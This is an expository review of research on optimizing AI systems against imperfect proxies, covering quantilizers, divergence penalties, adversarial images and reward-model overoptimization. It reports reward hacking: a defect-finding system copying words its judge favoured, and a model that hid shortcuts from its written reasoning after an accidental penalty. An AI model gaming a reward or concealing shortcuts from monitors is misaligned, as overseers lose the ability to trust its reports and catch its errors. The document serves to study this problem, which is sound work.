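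Quantilizers have a related weakness. Kwa and colleagues considered a system that picks at random among outputs scoring above a threshold. If the error in the score is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, expected true value falls back to the starting average as the threshold rises, because the highest scores increasingly come from large errors rather than good outputs. A quantilizer with a very small q would therefore bring more risk and almost no benefit.

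The result reverses when errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. True value then rises without limit as developers weaken the penalty, as long as outputs can be arbitrarily good. To see which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although one model's results on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for text that the larger model, Starling 7B-alpha, would overrate. Using the best example they found in 1% of replies would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by only about 0.02. The search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible texts, so higher-scoring ones may exist.

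The weaker assumption is that the proxy's errors are independent of true value. Suppose a proxy scores very good and very bad outputs without error but scores ordinary ones noisily. If the noise is large enough, the highest scores go to ordinary outputs with large positive errors, and true value never rises above the ordinary range. This can happen even if the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues think some dependence between error and true value explains why Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw true performance fall under optimization. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why chatbot training works as well as it does.

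Developers could also cap the reward, which would rule out heavy tails. But a trading AI with a capped reward would have no incentive to limit losses beyond the cap.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend a different penalty. They assume the proxy has a correlation r with true reward across the situations the starting system encounters. For example, when people drive normally, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing such a proxy lowers true reward below its starting level.

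Their penalty uses the chi-squared divergence, χ², which is the starting system's average of (new probability / old probability − 1)². Squaring makes rare but enormous increases expensive. For the heavy-tailed errors in the table, χ² is about 100,000 in the second row and 100 million in the third, while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. With gains measured in the starting system's standard deviations, their guarantee is

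true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r.

If r is 0.8 and the proxy rises by 2, the true gain is at least 0.25 when χ² is 9. When χ² is 16, the lower bound is −0.5, so true reward might have fallen.

The usual penalty compares the actions two systems would take in the same situation. Laidlaw and colleagues also change this, comparing how often each system ends up in a given situation and takes a given action. A small change in actions can lead to very different situations. For example, a driver who steers one degree further left may soon be in the wrong lane.

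They tested the penalty on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and chatbot training. Penalizing changes in the situations reached led to higher true reward in all four, and chi-squared divergence often did better than KL divergence. In some settings, they struggled to find a strength for the usual penalty that prevented hacking and still allowed a worthwhile improvement. But their method uses another learned model to estimate the divergence, so the mathematical guarantee depends on that model being accurate. The guarantee also doesn't cover situations the starting system never encounters, where the divergence is infinite, and a new kind of solution may require reaching them.

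### Whether developers would accept the cost

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) does not expect satisficers and quantilizers to be cost-effective, because they restrict all of an AI's planning, including the harmless parts, and so would significantly reduce performance. It also discusses shortening the AI's planning horizon. For example, developers can train a coding agent to write tests and write code separately, so that it isn't rewarded for writing tests its own code will easily pass. A crude version of this might leave the agent unable to plan far ahead, an ability many customers would want.

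How much performance a quantilizer gives up depends on the task. If one human attempt in a hundred succeeds and the proxy can recognize success, q = 0.01 is enough. If only one in a billion would succeed, q must be around one in a billion for the AI to succeed reliably. The guarantee is then useless unless disasters are much rarer than that in the base distribution. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the tasks people most want a superhuman AI to do.

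Developers already accept some limits on optimization, because without a penalty, a chatbot trained hard against a reward model eventually writes nonsense that nobody would pay for. They have less incentive to limit optimization when too much of it produces something that looks better to customers, as it might if a model had learned to exploit customers' mistakes.

*Embedded Agency* describes q as a knob that seems to improve performance as one turns it, while the risk grows until the system fails, possibly suddenly. Marklund and colleagues' Goldilocks' Law does not show where to stop. A developer who cuts q from 0.01 to 0.001 immediately gets a higher-scoring product. The limit on expected harm also rises tenfold, but that increase may not show up in any test. If a competitor has already made the same cut, a developer who keeps the safer setting will be selling a weaker product.

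## What experiments on image classifiers and reward models show

Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune ran a version of Soares's test long before he proposed it. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015), they searched for images that would score as highly as possible on two classifiers, one for photographs of objects and one for handwritten digits. Some searches made random changes to a set of images and kept the highest-scoring results, while others adjusted the pixels directly. The classifiers labelled many of the final images with over 99% confidence, but people saw only static or abstract patterns. When they retrained the classifiers to reject these images, the photograph classifier became harder to fool, but new searches still fooled the digit classifier.

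Both classifiers were accurate on ordinary pictures, so this is the failure the critics would predict. But the result depends on how developers train the classifier. In adversarial training, they alter each training picture slightly, in whatever way most increases the classifier's error, and train it to give the right label anyway. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues, in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019), maximized the scores of a classifier trained this way and got images that people could recognize. However, their search for high scores could move only a limited distance from its starting image.

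Adversarial training relies on knowing which changes to an input leave its correct label the same. A tiny change to the pixels never turns a picture of a dog into a picture of a cat, so developers can automatically give altered pictures their original labels. Nobody has an equivalent rule for plans, because one wrong digit in a dose can turn a good plan into a terrible one.

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, produced recognizable images without adversarial training. They used CLIP, a family of models that score how well a picture matches text. Adjusting the pixels directly to match a description still produced noise. They then built each picture as a sum of layers, from a single block of colour up to a 224-by-224 grid, and adjusted all the layers at once. They also randomly shifted the picture and added noise during the search, so it had to score well in many slightly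 different versions. This produced volcanoes, winter scenes of Cambridge and recognizable national flags, although the quality varied.

The search still exploited the fact that CLIP gives a high score to a picture with the words of the description written in it, so Fort and Whitaker had to penalize pictures that looked like text.

I think both sides can cite this result as support. CLIP can give high scores both to a natural-looking volcano and to noise. It has learned a lot about what volcanoes look like, as Grace would expect, but its score doesn't reliably distinguish them from noise. To get the natural-looking volcano, Fort and Whitaker had to add their own knowledge that natural images combine coarse shapes with fine detail.

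Larger models were still vulnerable to adversarial images in 2024, when researchers built some that fooled GPT-4, Claude and Gemini. In February 2025, Fort and Whitaker wrote that no defence had yet worked at scale.

### Optimizing against a reward model

Unlike the image experiments, the language-model experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how much optimization a proxy can take before it fails. Because human judgments are expensive, the team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) in place of people. This model scored 100,000 pairs of answers and labelled the one with the higher score, called the gold reward, as the preferred answer. The team used 90% of these labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies.

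They then optimized a language model against each proxy in two ways. Best-of-n draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats when n is 1,000.

One of their test questions was a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" As n grew, best-of-n chose these answers:

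| Answers drawn | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Drawing 100 answers instead of 10 changed the selected answer from the right one to nonsense. However, results for single questions are erratic, and the gold reward later recovered. The gold reward is also an imperfect substitute for human judgment, since it is higher for the pothole answer than for the sponge answer.

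Averaged over many questions, the results were much smoother. With d = √KL, and the starting model's average gold reward set to zero, the gold reward followed

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d).

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, α is how steeply the gold reward rises at first, and β is how quickly the gains fade. The slope of the best-of-n curve is α − 2βd, so the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β), and returns to zero at d = α/β. Since the KL divergence is d², the whole gain is lost at four times the KL divergence of the peak.

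For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats, which takes about 150 answers. It returns to zero at 16 nats, which takes about 24 million. For reinforcement learning, by the same calculation, the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at d = e^(α/β), where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and the formula then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, so the same KL divergence doesn't mean the same amount of optimization for both methods. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the curves looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

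#### What made overoptimization better or worse

In reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaked later and higher with larger proxies, because β shrank as the proxy grew while α stayed nearly the same. Training on more labels also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. These results support Grace's view that better learning makes a proxy safer to use, at least over the range tested.

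A larger language model did not overoptimize more. The model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than the one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The gap between proxy score and gold reward was also about the same. This is mildly reassuring, but the team tested only two sizes.

A KL penalty acted like early stopping. At any given distance from the starting model, the gold reward was no higher with the penalty than without it. The result is consistent with the theoretical doubts about relying on a KL penalty alone, though Gao and colleagues warned that it might depend on their training settings.

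Kwa and colleagues' results imply that light-tailed noise independent of true value doesn't explain the decline. Gao and colleagues suspected that the decline came mainly from answers unlike those the proxy had been trained on. For example, a proxy might learn to score longer answers higher and keep doing so after extra length stops improving them.

Retraining the proxy on fresh labels might therefore help. Under the formula for reinforcement learning, doing so k times at equal steps during optimization would add a gain of βd ln k. The team derived this by assuming that α and β stay constant, but did not test it.

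These results cover only part of the problem of optimizing for learned human values. No people judged the answers, so the experiments leave out errors in human judgment. The language models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might not hold for models that could.

#### Training without a separate reward model

Some developers skip the reward model and train a language model directly on comparisons. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar rise and fall in performance with three such methods. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts and used GPT-4 to judge the summaries. Models allowed to drift far from their starting point often performed best after training on a quarter of the data, then got worse.

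The model with 1 billion parameters overoptimized almost immediately, while the one with 6.9 billion was less prone to it and, with one method, showed little or no decline. This doesn't necessarily contradict Gao and colleagues' findings, because in direct training the same network learns the preferences and writes the answers, so a larger network may also be a better proxy.

### How much more data helps

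Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. With M comparisons and a limit of K nats on the KL divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K).

Their theory assumes that the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a bell curve. The expected value of the best of m draws is at most σ√(2 ln m) above the average, where σ is the standard deviation. Since M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about the rest, extra data raise the maximum gain very slowly. The KL limit, K, separately caps the gain at σ√(2K).

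If gains are proportional to √(ln M), going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises them by only 25%. Another hundredfold increase, to 30 million, adds about 17%. Each hundredfold increase also justifies only ln 100, or about 4.6, more nats of optimization.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then drew up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached. With two fitted constants, √(ln M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation between proxies, and still about 95% when random noise changed a third of the labels. Growth proportional to M or √M fit much worse, but ln M fit almost as well as √(ln M), so the results support slow growth more strongly than they support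 the exact formula.

This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to make a proxy much better by collecting more comparisons. But it provides little evidence about catastrophe. Gains grow slowly in the theory partly because exceptional answers are rare, which would limit even a perfect proxy. Like Marklund and colleagues' main theorem, the theory also leaves out most of the generalization that Grace relies on. In the experiments, the team used the gold reward to find the best stopping point, which developers can't do for human values because they have no gold reward.

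### Whether a decline is inevitable

An imperfect proxy does not always cause a rise and fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so more optimization does no harm.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, analysed what happens when a proxy gets the ranking wrong. If they rank all possible answers by proxy score, the effect of best-of-n depends on how true reward changes along that ranking:

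| True reward near the bottom of the ranking | True reward near the top | Effect of drawing more answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rises with proxy score | Rises with proxy score | Steady improvement |
| Rises | Falls | Improvement, then decline |
| Falls | Rises | Decline, then improvement |
| Falls | Falls | Steady decline |

The paper's claim that these are the only possibilities for any bounded true reward is too broad. The table is right if true reward changes direction at most once along the ranking. Suppose instead that answers are worth 1 if they rank between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and 0 otherwise. Best-of-n then gives an average true reward of 0.40 when n is 1, 0.61 when n is 3, 0.05 when n is 50 and 0.63 when n is 1,000. So a developer who sees performance rise, or even recover after a fall, can't rule out a later decline.

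Khalaf and colleagues also tested a gentler version of best-of-n, which chooses randomly among the answers drawn but favours those with higher scores. In one experiment where the proxy was wrong only for the top 5% of answers, the gentler version achieved roughly 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n with about 50 or more draws. But they needed true scores to decide how strongly to favour high-scoring answers. For human values, true scores are hardest to get for plans unlike any that people have tried.

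A proxy can also improve while true performance stays the same. Wahi describes a company's AI system that looked for defects and explained its findings, which an automated judge then graded. A change to the system's instructions made it copy words that the judge scored highly. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

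### An accidental penalty at Google

Developers also train models on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that when a checker evaluates only the final answer, a lucky guess with an invented explanation earns the same reward as sound reasoning. Developers can sometimes catch such shortcuts by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

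*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this case to explain why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

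The true objective was for the model to stop taking shortcuts, while the proxy was written reasoning that didn't mention any. This was one accidental penalty, not a learned model of human values, so it isn't evidence of how well such a model would hold up under optimization. But it does show a danger that the gold-reward experiments could not. At Google, optimizing the proxy made the model's reasoning a less reliable way to notice shortcuts, whereas Gao and colleagues could see the gold reward falling as the proxy score rose.
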